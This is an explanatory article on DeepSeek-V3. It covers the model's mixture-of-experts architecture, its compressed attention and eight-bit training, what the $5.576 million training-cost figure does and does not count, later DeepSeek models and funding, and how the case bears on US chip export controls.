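# DeepSeek-V3: the $5.6 million training run and the export-control debate

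## What DeepSeek-V3 is and how it was trained

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and run the model on their own hardware. DeepSeek said the final training run, which produced the released model, cost $5.576 million. This low figure started a dispute about what AI models cost and whether American restrictions on chip sales to China were working.

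DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. When V3's weights appeared online on 25 December 2024, with no announcement or documentation, the programmer Simon Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, described the company as an arm of the fund. His description predates DeepSeek's first funding round, which closed in June 2026 with about 10 billion yuan from Tencent, the largest outside investor, according to the Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*.

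DeepSeek published the model's documentation a day after the weights. DeepSeek (2024) announced that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.) The released files hold 685 billion parameters because they include a 14-billion-parameter add-on that predicts an extra token. Willison (2024) pointed out in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that DeepSeek disclosed very little about the training text beyond calling it diverse and high-quality.

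Nearly all the computing went into pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across the training set. This took 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips about 55 days. DeepSeek then extended the length of text the model can handle to 128,000 tokens, fine-tuned it on example answers, and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. It also used distillation, training V3 on the outputs of a model from its own R1 series, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek built the version of R1 it released in January 2025 on V3.

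### The path of one token

V3 has 61 layers. A token enters as a list of 7,168 numbers, and each layer changes that list in two steps: attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. The first three layers use an ordinary feed-forward network. The other 58 use a mixture of experts (MoE), which has 256 small "routed" networks and one shared expert. Each token uses the shared expert and only 8 of the routed networks.

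Each routed expert $i$ has a learned vector $e_i$. For a token with vector $u$, the router computes a score between 0 and 1,

$$s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(u \cdot e_i),$$

adds a bias $b_i$ to each score, and picks the 8 experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$. The output of the step is then

$$h = u + E_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i \in \text{top 8}} \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{top 8}} s_j}\, E_i(u).$$

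The bias affects which experts the router picks but is not used in the output formula. It helps balance load across the experts, which sit on different chips. If most tokens go to the same few experts, the chips holding them fall behind and the rest have to wait. The usual solution is to add a penalty for imbalance to the quantity that training minimises, but reducing that penalty competes with learning to predict text. DeepSeek relied mostly on the biases instead. After every training step, it lowered $b_i$ for each overloaded expert and raised it for each underloaded one by the same small fixed amount (0.001 for most of the run).

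Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.70 for a token and has a bias of −0.02, while a less busy expert scores 0.69 and has no bias. The bias lowers the overloaded expert's score to 0.68, so the token goes to the less busy expert. The model still weights that expert's output by its original score, without any bias. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to guard against extreme imbalance within a single text.

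The advertised size is easy to check. Each expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers, about 44 million parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, took the dimensions from the model's public configuration file and multiplied them out:

$$58 \times 256 \times 3 \times 2048 \times 7168 \approx 653 \text{ billion}.$$

The routed experts account for nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters. Each token passes through nine experts in each of the 58 layers that contain them, or about 23 billion parameters. Attention makes up most of the other 14 billion active parameters.

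This reduces the computation needed for training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers on the hardware side of the project, puts that computation at about 250 billion FLOP (arithmetic operations) per token. It gives figures of 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 394 billion for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, both of which are dense models that use every parameter for every token. The paper describes the saving as an order of magnitude, which is right for the comparison with Llama, but the saving compared with the Qwen model is a little over a third.

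### Compressing the keys and values

Attention compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then adds up the earlier tokens' "values", weighted by how well their keys match. Models store the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. V3 has 128 attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel, and each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token. Storing all of them would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, that is about 4 megabytes per token, so a text of 100,000 tokens would fill the memory of five H800s.

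Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek had introduced with its V2 model earlier in 2024, compresses the keys and values of all the heads together. One learned matrix squeezes the token's vector down to a "latent" of 512 numbers, and other learned matrices can expand the latent into keys and values for each head. The cache holds only the latent, plus one 64-number key, common to all heads, that carries the token's position. The total is

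$$(512 + 64) \times 61 \times 2 = 70{,}272 \text{ bytes},$$

which matches the 70 KB per token that Zhao and colleagues report. They give 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 KB for Qwen2.5 72B, and both of those models already economise by letting groups of heads share keys and values.

MLA uses less memory but more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated that when V3 generates text, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters do once the preceding text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. In DeepSeek's own V2 experiments, MLA gave better model quality than the head-sharing methods, but Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results.

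### Eight-bit training and the extra token

Most large models of the time were trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format that halves the memory per number and roughly doubles the chip's peak speed. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so if a long row of numbers shares one scale and contains one very large entry, the small entries round to almost zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each group of 128 consecutive activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) its own scale, and did the same for each 128 × 128 block of weights.

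When the H800's matrix units add up 8-bit products, they keep only 13 fraction bits, so errors build up over a long sum. To limit these errors, DeepSeek's code moved the partial sums to full 32-bit registers at regular intervals. DeepSeek also kept the more sensitive parts of the network, including the router, in higher precision.

Zhao and colleagues report that in trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, FP8 training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% relative to 16-bit training. Nobody trained a 16-bit version of V3 for comparison, so applying this result to the full-size model is an extrapolation, though a modest one.

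Multi-token prediction, a smaller addition, trains an extra one-layer module to predict the token after next, which gives the network more to learn from at each position. When the model is in use, the same module can predict a token ahead, and the main network checks that prediction as part of its normal computation. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions are accepted and that the model generates text 1.8 times as fast.

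### Slow links between chips

An MoE model of this size does not fit on one server. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 chips in 8 servers (nodes), four experts to a chip. Most of a token's 8 experts are therefore on other chips, so in each of the 58 MoE layers, the chip processing the token has to send its vector to them and get the results back.

NVLink carries this traffic between the eight chips inside a node, and InfiniBand carries it between nodes. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with US export rules, cutting NVLink bandwidth to 400 GB/s from the unrestricted H100's 900 GB/s but leaving InfiniBand unchanged. Zhao and colleagues give the H800's NVLink bandwidth as 200 GB/s in each direction, about 160 of it usable, compared with 50 GB/s for each InfiniBand connection, about 40 of it usable.

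Epoch AI roughly calculated how long communication between chips could take. For each of 14.8 trillion tokens, 7,168 numbers of 16 bits each are sent to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, for a total of about $10^{20}$ bytes. If all of it went over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s per chip, the cluster would need 11 days and 7 hours. This covers only the outward trip in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Adding a return trip of the same size, and both trips again for the backward pass that works out the corrections, brings communication to about 45 days, compared with 55 days for the whole run. Epoch AI allowed more time than this for collecting the experts' results, and thought the total could easily exceed 55 days.

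The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and it is also too high because Epoch AI did not account for DeepSeek sending tokens to the experts in 8-bit form and using 16 bits only for the results coming back. This halves the estimated time spent sending tokens to the experts, to about five and a half days.

A restriction on the router halves the communication time again. DeepSeek put the experts in 8 groups of 32, one group per node, and allowed each token to use experts on at most 4 nodes. The token crosses InfiniBand once per node, and NVLink then copies it to the chips in that node that need it. The outward trip takes just under three days and the return trip about five and a half. Doubling for the backward pass gives roughly 17 days at full link speed, or 21 at the usable speed. These figures leave out delays and the forwarding inside each node. DeepSeek estimated that communication between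 nodes took about as long as computation.

DeepSeek also overlapped communication with computation, using a scheduling method called DualPipe. It pairs a forward pass on one small batch of text with a backward pass on another. Each pass is split into attention, sending data out, expert computation and collecting results, and these steps are ordered so that the chip computes for one batch while the other's data is being sent. DualPipe also feeds batches into the stack of layers from both ends, which shortens the time that chips at one end sit idle. This takes more memory, since each chip has to hold two sets of parameters.

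Moving the data takes processing power too. DeepSeek wrote its own communication code, which reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks, about 15%, for communication. DeepSeek reported that with this code, almost all of the communication time overlapped with computation.

The NVLink cut hindered training indirectly, by limiting DeepSeek's options for splitting the model and moving data between chips. The 11-day figure concerns InfiniBand and would apply to an H100 cluster as well. Tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a large model, splits single matrices across the chips in a node. DeepSeek avoided it in training because it needs very fast links. Sending a token once per node and copying it locally also works better with faster NVLink, which is four times as fast as InfiniBand on the H800 and would be nine times as fast on an H100.

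Epoch AI estimated that, even after all this work, utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's calculations, was about 23%. It remarked that the mystery was why the run had been so expensive. Its estimate assumed the slower plug-in-card version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek used the faster SXM version, which would lower the figure to about 17%. Both percentages somewhat understate how efficiently the chips were used, because they compare the run with the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and part of the work ran in 16 bits, which is slower.

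The speed of the links between chips also limits how fast the finished model can generate text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, if communication were the only constraint, one user could receive at most 67 tokens per second over InfiniBand. The same calculation gives about 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that joins 72 chips with fast links, though they stress that nobody has tested this. They also write that DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that the company deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

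### How it scored at launch

DeepSeek itself ran the tests comparing V3 with the leading models of late 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open-weight model. Scores are percentages, except for Codeforces, a programming contest site, where they are percentiles among human competitors.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
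|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions across many subjects) | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Codeforces | 51.6 | 23.6 | 20.3 | 25.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |

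V3 beat Llama and GPT-4o on every test in the comparison. Claude scored higher than V3 on general knowledge, science and software repair. V3's large leads were in mathematics and contest programming, where distillation from a reasoning model would help most. The comparison omits OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that was already on sale. Willison reported at the time on an outside test by Paul Gauthier, developer of the coding tool Aider, in which a preview of V3 scored 48.4% on Aider's programming leaderboard, second to o1. All of these scores are low by 2026 standards.

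### The March 2025 update

DeepSeek released a new version, V3-0324, three months later. The network's structure is exactly the same, and so is the pretrained base model. DeepSeek changed what came after pretraining, using reinforcement learning techniques from R1, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *暴击GPT-4.5,DeepSeek-V3-0324官方报告出炉!系统提示、最佳温度全放出*, reported. The model card from DeepSeek lists these gains:

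| Test | V3 | V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 81.2 |
| GPQA | 59.1 | 68.4 |
| AIME | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.2 | 49.2 |

A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the large jump in the AIME score amounts to about six more correct answers. The improvement also appeared outside DeepSeek's own tests. Willison relayed a new result from Gauthier, a score of 55% on the Aider test, which ranked second among models that do not reason at length before answering. This is a large improvement for a change that left the expensive part of training untouched.

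DeepSeek also moved the new version to the MIT licence (DeepSeek, 2025), a standard open-source licence that requires users to do little more than keep the copyright notice. It had released the original weights under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but banned certain applications, including military ones, and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same bans. Under the MIT licence, developers could use and modify the model commercially with "practically no limitations" (SiliconANGLE, 2025), though neither licence gave them the training data.

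DeepSeek has since replaced V3 several times. It released V3.1 and V3.2 in 2025 and a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to DeepSeek (2026). In September 2026, the company released V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model with a new architecture, which DeepSeek (2026) rated above the larger V4. It released an updated version of V4.1-Flash in October.

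## What the $5.6 million figure counts and leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the $5.576 million by multiplying the GPU hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, so the figure does not come from DeepSeek's accounts. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU hours, or 180,000 per trillion tokens. The later stages added less than 5% to that total.

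| Stage | GPU hours | At $1.50 | At $2 (DeepSeek) | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $3.996M | $5.328M | $7.992M |
| Extending the text length | 119,000 | $0.179M | $0.238M | $0.357M |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.008M | $0.010M | $0.015M |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $4.182M | $5.576M | $8.364M |

The range of rents comes from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI that covers Chinese companies training on similar chips. Moving the rent within that range changes the total by a few million dollars. What DeepSeek chose to count matters much more, and the company was open about this. It wrote that the total covers only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see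 what that part contributes.)

### Are the hours plausible?

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For V3's pretraining that gives

$$6 \times 37 \times 10^9 \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Spread over 2,664,000 chip-hours, this is about 343 trillion operations per second per chip. Epoch AI's utilisation figure of 23% is this rate divided by an assumed peak of 1,500 trillion. Utilisation is 17% against the 8-bit peak of the faster SXM version, and 35% against the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion.

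None of these percentages looks suspicious. Denain and Wu take 15% to 35% as the likely range for pretraining on H800s. If DeepSeek had used twice the hours it reported, utilisation calculated with Epoch AI's figure for peak performance would have been about 11%, which is hard to believe of a team that wrote its own communication code to keep the chips busy. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting.

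The check has a blind spot, however. Suppose DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens for twice as long, then halved both numbers in its report. Utilisation would come out exactly the same. Anyone can confirm the parameter count from the released files, but outsiders cannot confirm the hours or the tokens. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, made this point about the tokens in a footnote, while accepting the $6 million at face value. (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic.)

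Some people doubted that V3 was trained with only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP because the model was so good. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and scored well below it. Epoch AI answered that Llama lacked several of V3's architectural improvements, and that a dataset of 14.8 trillion tokens was in line with other models of this size. The reported figures are therefore plausible, but an outside check can't confirm them.

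Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, put V3's dimensions into general formulas for the cost of training a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. The formulas gave 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.5 million GPU hours and $2.9 million. The hours are close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million, but the dollar figure is about half of DeepSeek's, mainly because Press priced a chip at $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour.

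This agreement is partly luck, because two of Press's choices roughly cancel each other out. He assumed that most of the training used texts of 32,000 tokens, a length DeepSeek reached only in the extension stage, which inflates the estimate. He also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI's rule counts them as two, which lowers the estimate. His inputs also came from DeepSeek's own description of the model, so his calculation can check whether the company's numbers are consistent but not whether they are true.

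### The missing costs

The table lists 5,000 GPU hours for post-training, which is about two and a half hours on the whole cluster and costs $10,000. Yet much of V3's skill in mathematics came from this stage, through distillation from a model in the R1 series. The table does not include the cost of training that model.

The $5.6 million figure also leaves out failed attempts. In the Interconnects essay *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example from his own work. His team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for Tülu 3, and a figure like DeepSeek's would count only the last of them. Lambert guessed that pretraining experiments for V3 took two to four times the compute of the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million.

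The figure also leaves out staff pay. The technical report has 139 technical authors, and Lambert thought their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. Data can cost money too. DeepSeek has not given a cost for V3's training text, but its model card for V4 lists licensed data alongside public data from the internet.

The $5.6 million figure is based on renting 2,048 chips for two months. Buying them would cost about $61 million at the $30,000 per H100 that Lambert used, before servers, networking and electricity. A rental price is still a fair way to charge one run for its share of a cluster that will do other work afterwards. But a company starting from nothing could not do the run for $5.6 million unless somebody rented it the cluster and gave it DeepSeek's data and code. Lambert similarly argues that the figure would be true at face value if DeepSeek had released everything.

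In January 2026, two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on R&D compute, which made it clearer how much the cost of a final training run usually leaves out. R&D compute covers all the computing used to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final runs behind each company's released models, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

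| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | V3's $5.576M divided by that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $58M |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $45M |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $25M |

The last column is an illustration, not an estimate of what DeepSeek spent. The shares are very uncertain, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. They also cover all of a company's final runs over a year, whereas V3 was one of several models that DeepSeek released in 2024. Z.ai's spending excludes hardware it owns, which would be a serious omission for DeepSeek. Still, Lambert's guess about experiments, made a year earlier with a different method, gives a total of $17 million to $28 million including the final run, which overlaps the bottom of the range. V3 probably cost several times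 the headline figure to develop, but these comparisons don't support a figure of hundreds of millions for V3 alone.

### SemiAnalysis and the 50,000 chips

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that the $6 million figure was wrong as a cost for the model. They compared it to treating one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: around 10,000 H800s, around 10,000 H100s and, for the rest, H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China under later export rules. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

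Both numbers soon circulated, wrongly, as the "real" cost of DeepSeek's model. They describe a fleet that DeepSeek shared with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The two companies used it for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training, and most of it would have existed even if DeepSeek had never trained V3.

The estimate is also hard to assess. It rests on SemiAnalysis's own model of chip shipments, not on documents from DeepSeek. In the same article, SemiAnalysis was confident only that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. The article also mentions H20s on order, so it is unclear how many of the chips had arrived. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had found outside estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 chips, counted in units of the older A100. Amodei repeated the 50,000 figure but wrote that he could not be certain of it, and he corrected his earlier statement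 that all of the chips were H100s.

Counting chips of different speeds together makes the fleet look more powerful than it was. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 30,000 H20s are worth about 4,500 H100s for training. On that basis, SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips are equivalent to roughly 25,000 H100s.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, later told investors at a closed meeting that the company's computing power was about 20,000 "H-equivalents", according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the leaked transcript. Institutions that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that the transcript was genuine and that the meeting took place in May 2026. Liang gave his figure 16 months after SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000, and the digest does not define "H-equivalents", but the two figures are much closer than they appear. If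 DeepSeek's fleet grew in the meantime, SemiAnalysis's estimate was probably too high, though not wildly so.

### Comparing like with like

It is fairer to compare V3's final training run with another model's final run than with another company's whole budget, the comparison that caused much of the excitement. On the day DeepSeek published the report, Willison compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens, 11 times as many hours as V3. At $2 an hour, Llama's run would have cost $62 million.

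Llama has 11 times as many active parameters as V3 (405 billion against 37 billion), and its training took 11 times as many GPU hours. By the same six-operations rule, each chip did about 330 trillion useful operations per second in Meta's run and about 340 trillion in DeepSeek's. Since the speeds were nearly equal, the saving came from V3 needing less arithmetic. The eight-bit training and custom communication code seem to have done little more than offset the overhead of splitting the model into experts.

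Amodei argued that even this saving was unremarkable. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality had been falling by about a factor of four a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay in January 2025, cost "a few $10M's". On that trend, a model of equal quality should have cost a third to a quarter as much by then. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", and thought the real news was that a Chinese company had reached that point first.

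Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play the result down. He also had information that few others had, but readers can't check the parts that matter. Eight times V3's cost is $45 million, and "a few $10M's" could be $20 million or $50 million. The factor of two for quality is his own judgement, which he described as generous to DeepSeek. *Anthropic CEO*, a reply published on Hugging Face, objected that the Sonnet he praised for coding was a newer version than the one he used to date the comparison. If so, V3 was further behind Sonnet in coding but less far behind in time.

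Comparing V3 with Llama instead of Sonnet leads to a different conclusion. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3. A fourfold yearly decline would cut costs by a factor of 1.8 in five months, but V3 used one-eleventh as many GPU hours as Llama and scored higher on most of the tests that DeepSeek ran. Amodei may well be right about the trend inside the leading American companies, but V3 was a large jump in training efficiency among models whose training costs were public.

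### How the figure became R1's

The stock market did not collapse when DeepSeek published the $5.576 million training cost figure on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks and sold for $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Epoch AI thought most of this price gap came from OpenAI's profit margin. R1 drew far more attention than V3 had, including to V3's training cost.

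Epoch AI noticed at the time that people kept confusing V3's pretraining with the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1. The confusion persisted in a passage in *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper about long-form writing with language models, which gives R1's training cost as about $5.58 million and compares it with more than $100 million for GPT-4.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites a CNBC report of 27 January that Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 17% in a sell-off over DeepSeek's cheaper model. Investors worried that AI companies would buy fewer chips if a good model needed only 2,048 of them for two months. Amodei found the fall "baffling". He expected companies to spend any savings on training better models, because those would be worth so much more. Patel and colleagues also thought cheaper models would increase demand, and pointed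 to rising prices for H100s. Neither argument depends on whether the $5.6 million was accurate. The figure had been public for a month when the shares fell, so it is doubtful that it alone moved the market.

R1's own cost came out in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The supplementary material gave a figure of $294,000. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, in Scientific American, explained that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks down the $294,000. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU hours.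 The total is about 147,000 GPU hours, again priced at $2 per hour.

Epoch AI had estimated that this step cost about $1 million, more than three times the disclosed figure, though it warned that it had guessed the batch size. The disclosure counts more against SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek left the compute out of the first R1 paper because the amount would reveal more chips than the company admitted to having. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, training R1 took a quarter as many chips as training V3.

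The $294,000 figure is as narrow as the $5.576 million one. It excludes the cost of training V3 and of the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.

### What DeepSeek has spent since

DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (about $167 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025, counting both rented servers and purchased chips, according to 2026 press reports relayed by 张 in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. That is about 30 times the cost of V3's final run, but it covers serving users as well as research. DeepSeek did not comment on the reports.

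Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies is also in doubt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute alone in 2024. Counting the chips DeepSeek already owned would narrow the gap but not close it, since SemiAnalysis estimates that the entire fleet, built up over several years, cost $1.6 billion.

The same reports put DeepSeek's infrastructure spending in the first seven months of 2026 at about 11 billion yuan, or roughly $1.6 billion. That is as much as SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost of all the servers the company had at the start of 2025. DeepSeek, at least, has used more computing as its models became cheaper to train, as Amodei and SemiAnalysis predicted.

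DeepSeek's final runs have grown more slowly. The Decoder reported that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, trained on 33 trillion tokens. It has 49 billion active parameters, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operations rule, three times V3's total. At V3's cost per operation, that would cost about $16 million, though V4 has a different architecture and DeepSeek's chips may not have run at the same efficiency.

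DeepSeek no longer depends on its parent company's money for this spending. Its June 2026 funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, according to Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026). A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion, The Information reported in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek planned to spend that money on training models, computing infrastructure and hiring, according to a Chinese press report cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

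## What the case shows about chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, under a policy of refusing applications by default. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and had a speed score of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. Nvidia's A100, then in wide use, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600 GB/s.

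The newer H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Nvidia made the H800 by keeping that speed and reducing the link bandwidth to 400 GB/s. It could then sell the H800 in China without a licence, even though the chip's score was more than three times the speed threshold. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), an essay by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, the Commerce Department realised its mistake within about a month but took until October 2023 to correct it. The revised rule dropped the bandwidth threshold, so a chip that was fast enough was controlled regardless of its links, and the H800 was barred. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, a much slower chip with fast links.

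| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | High-Flyer buys about 10,000 A100s |
| October 2022 | US restricts the A100 and H100 |
| March 2023 | Nvidia introduces the H800 for China |
| October 2023 | US bars the H800 |
| Late 2024 | DeepSeek trains V3 on 2,048 H800s |
| April 2025 | US stops sales of the H20 |
| July–August 2025 | US agrees to license the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue |
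| December 2025–January 2026 | US opens the faster H200 to licensing, for a 25% cut |
| November 2026 | US restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries |

DeepSeek trained V3 a year after the H800 ban but probably had the chips before the ban. Amodei thought so, and the ban stopped new shipments but didn't affect chips already in China. This is an inference from the dates, not from purchase records.

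Lin and Heim argue that correcting the export controls earlier would have made V3 harder to train, because DeepSeek would have needed H20s, which have a peak speed 6.7 times lower than the H100's. At that ratio, training on 2,048 chips would have taken a year instead of 55 days. The slowdown would probably have been smaller, because V3's run left most of the H800s' peak speed unused, and the H20's faster links would have let DeepSeek use a larger share of the chip's peak speed. But even at its peak, an H20 is slower than the H800s ran during V3's training.

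### Three readings of V3

John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. American companies could respond to any problem by adding more chips, so they had little pressure to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not do that, so they looked for efficient ways to train. Villasenor thought China would inevitably make its own advanced chips, and would then have both the chips and the methods. His argument depends on the accuracy of DeepSeek's cost claims, which have held up reasonably well for the final training run.

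Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a different objection, which depends less on V3. He called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). According to KrASIA, he said on an earnings call that month that American policy was based on the assumption that China could not make AI chips, and that this assumption was "clearly wrong". In his view, China would have AI either way, and the question was whether it would run on American hardware. Huang had an obvious interest in the answer, since Nvidia announced on the same call a $4.5 billion inventory charge from the ban on H20 sales (Fortune, 2025).

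Amodei and the RAND essay argue that the controls work with a delay. A company can train for a while on chips it bought before a ban, but it falls behind as its competitors buy newer ones. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that V3 therefore does not show that they failed. Lin and Heim add that chips matter well beyond the final training run. A company with more of them can run more experiments, generate more synthetic data and serve more users, and reasoning models use a lot of computing each time they answer.

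On this account, cheaper training makes the controls more important because whoever has the most chips gains the most from each improvement in efficiency. *DeepSeek's Lesson* estimates that such improvements halve the required computing every eight months.

The RAND essay also argues, more modestly, that V3 is a weak test of the controls. DeepSeek acquired its A100s before the controls began and its H800s through a gap that the government later closed. V3 is therefore good evidence against the October 2022 rule, which allowed the sale of a chip with the H100's full arithmetic speed, but it provides little evidence about the 2023 rule. Because DeepSeek bought most of its chips legally, the case counts against both Villasenor's argument and Amodei's claim that the company's mixed collection of chips shows the controls "are actually working and adapting".

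Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing but stresses that they did not stop DeepSeek. It attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data "rather than access to the most advanced chips", but this understates the importance of the H800 chip.

### Whether scarcity caused the innovations

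DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, felt short of chips. In July 2024, five months before V3 came out, an interviewer asked him whether he planned to raise money. He answered that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Both sides can use the interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Villasenor's argument depends on DeepSeek having felt pressure from the controls, and Lin and Heim cite a similar remark by Liang as evidence that the controls hurt.

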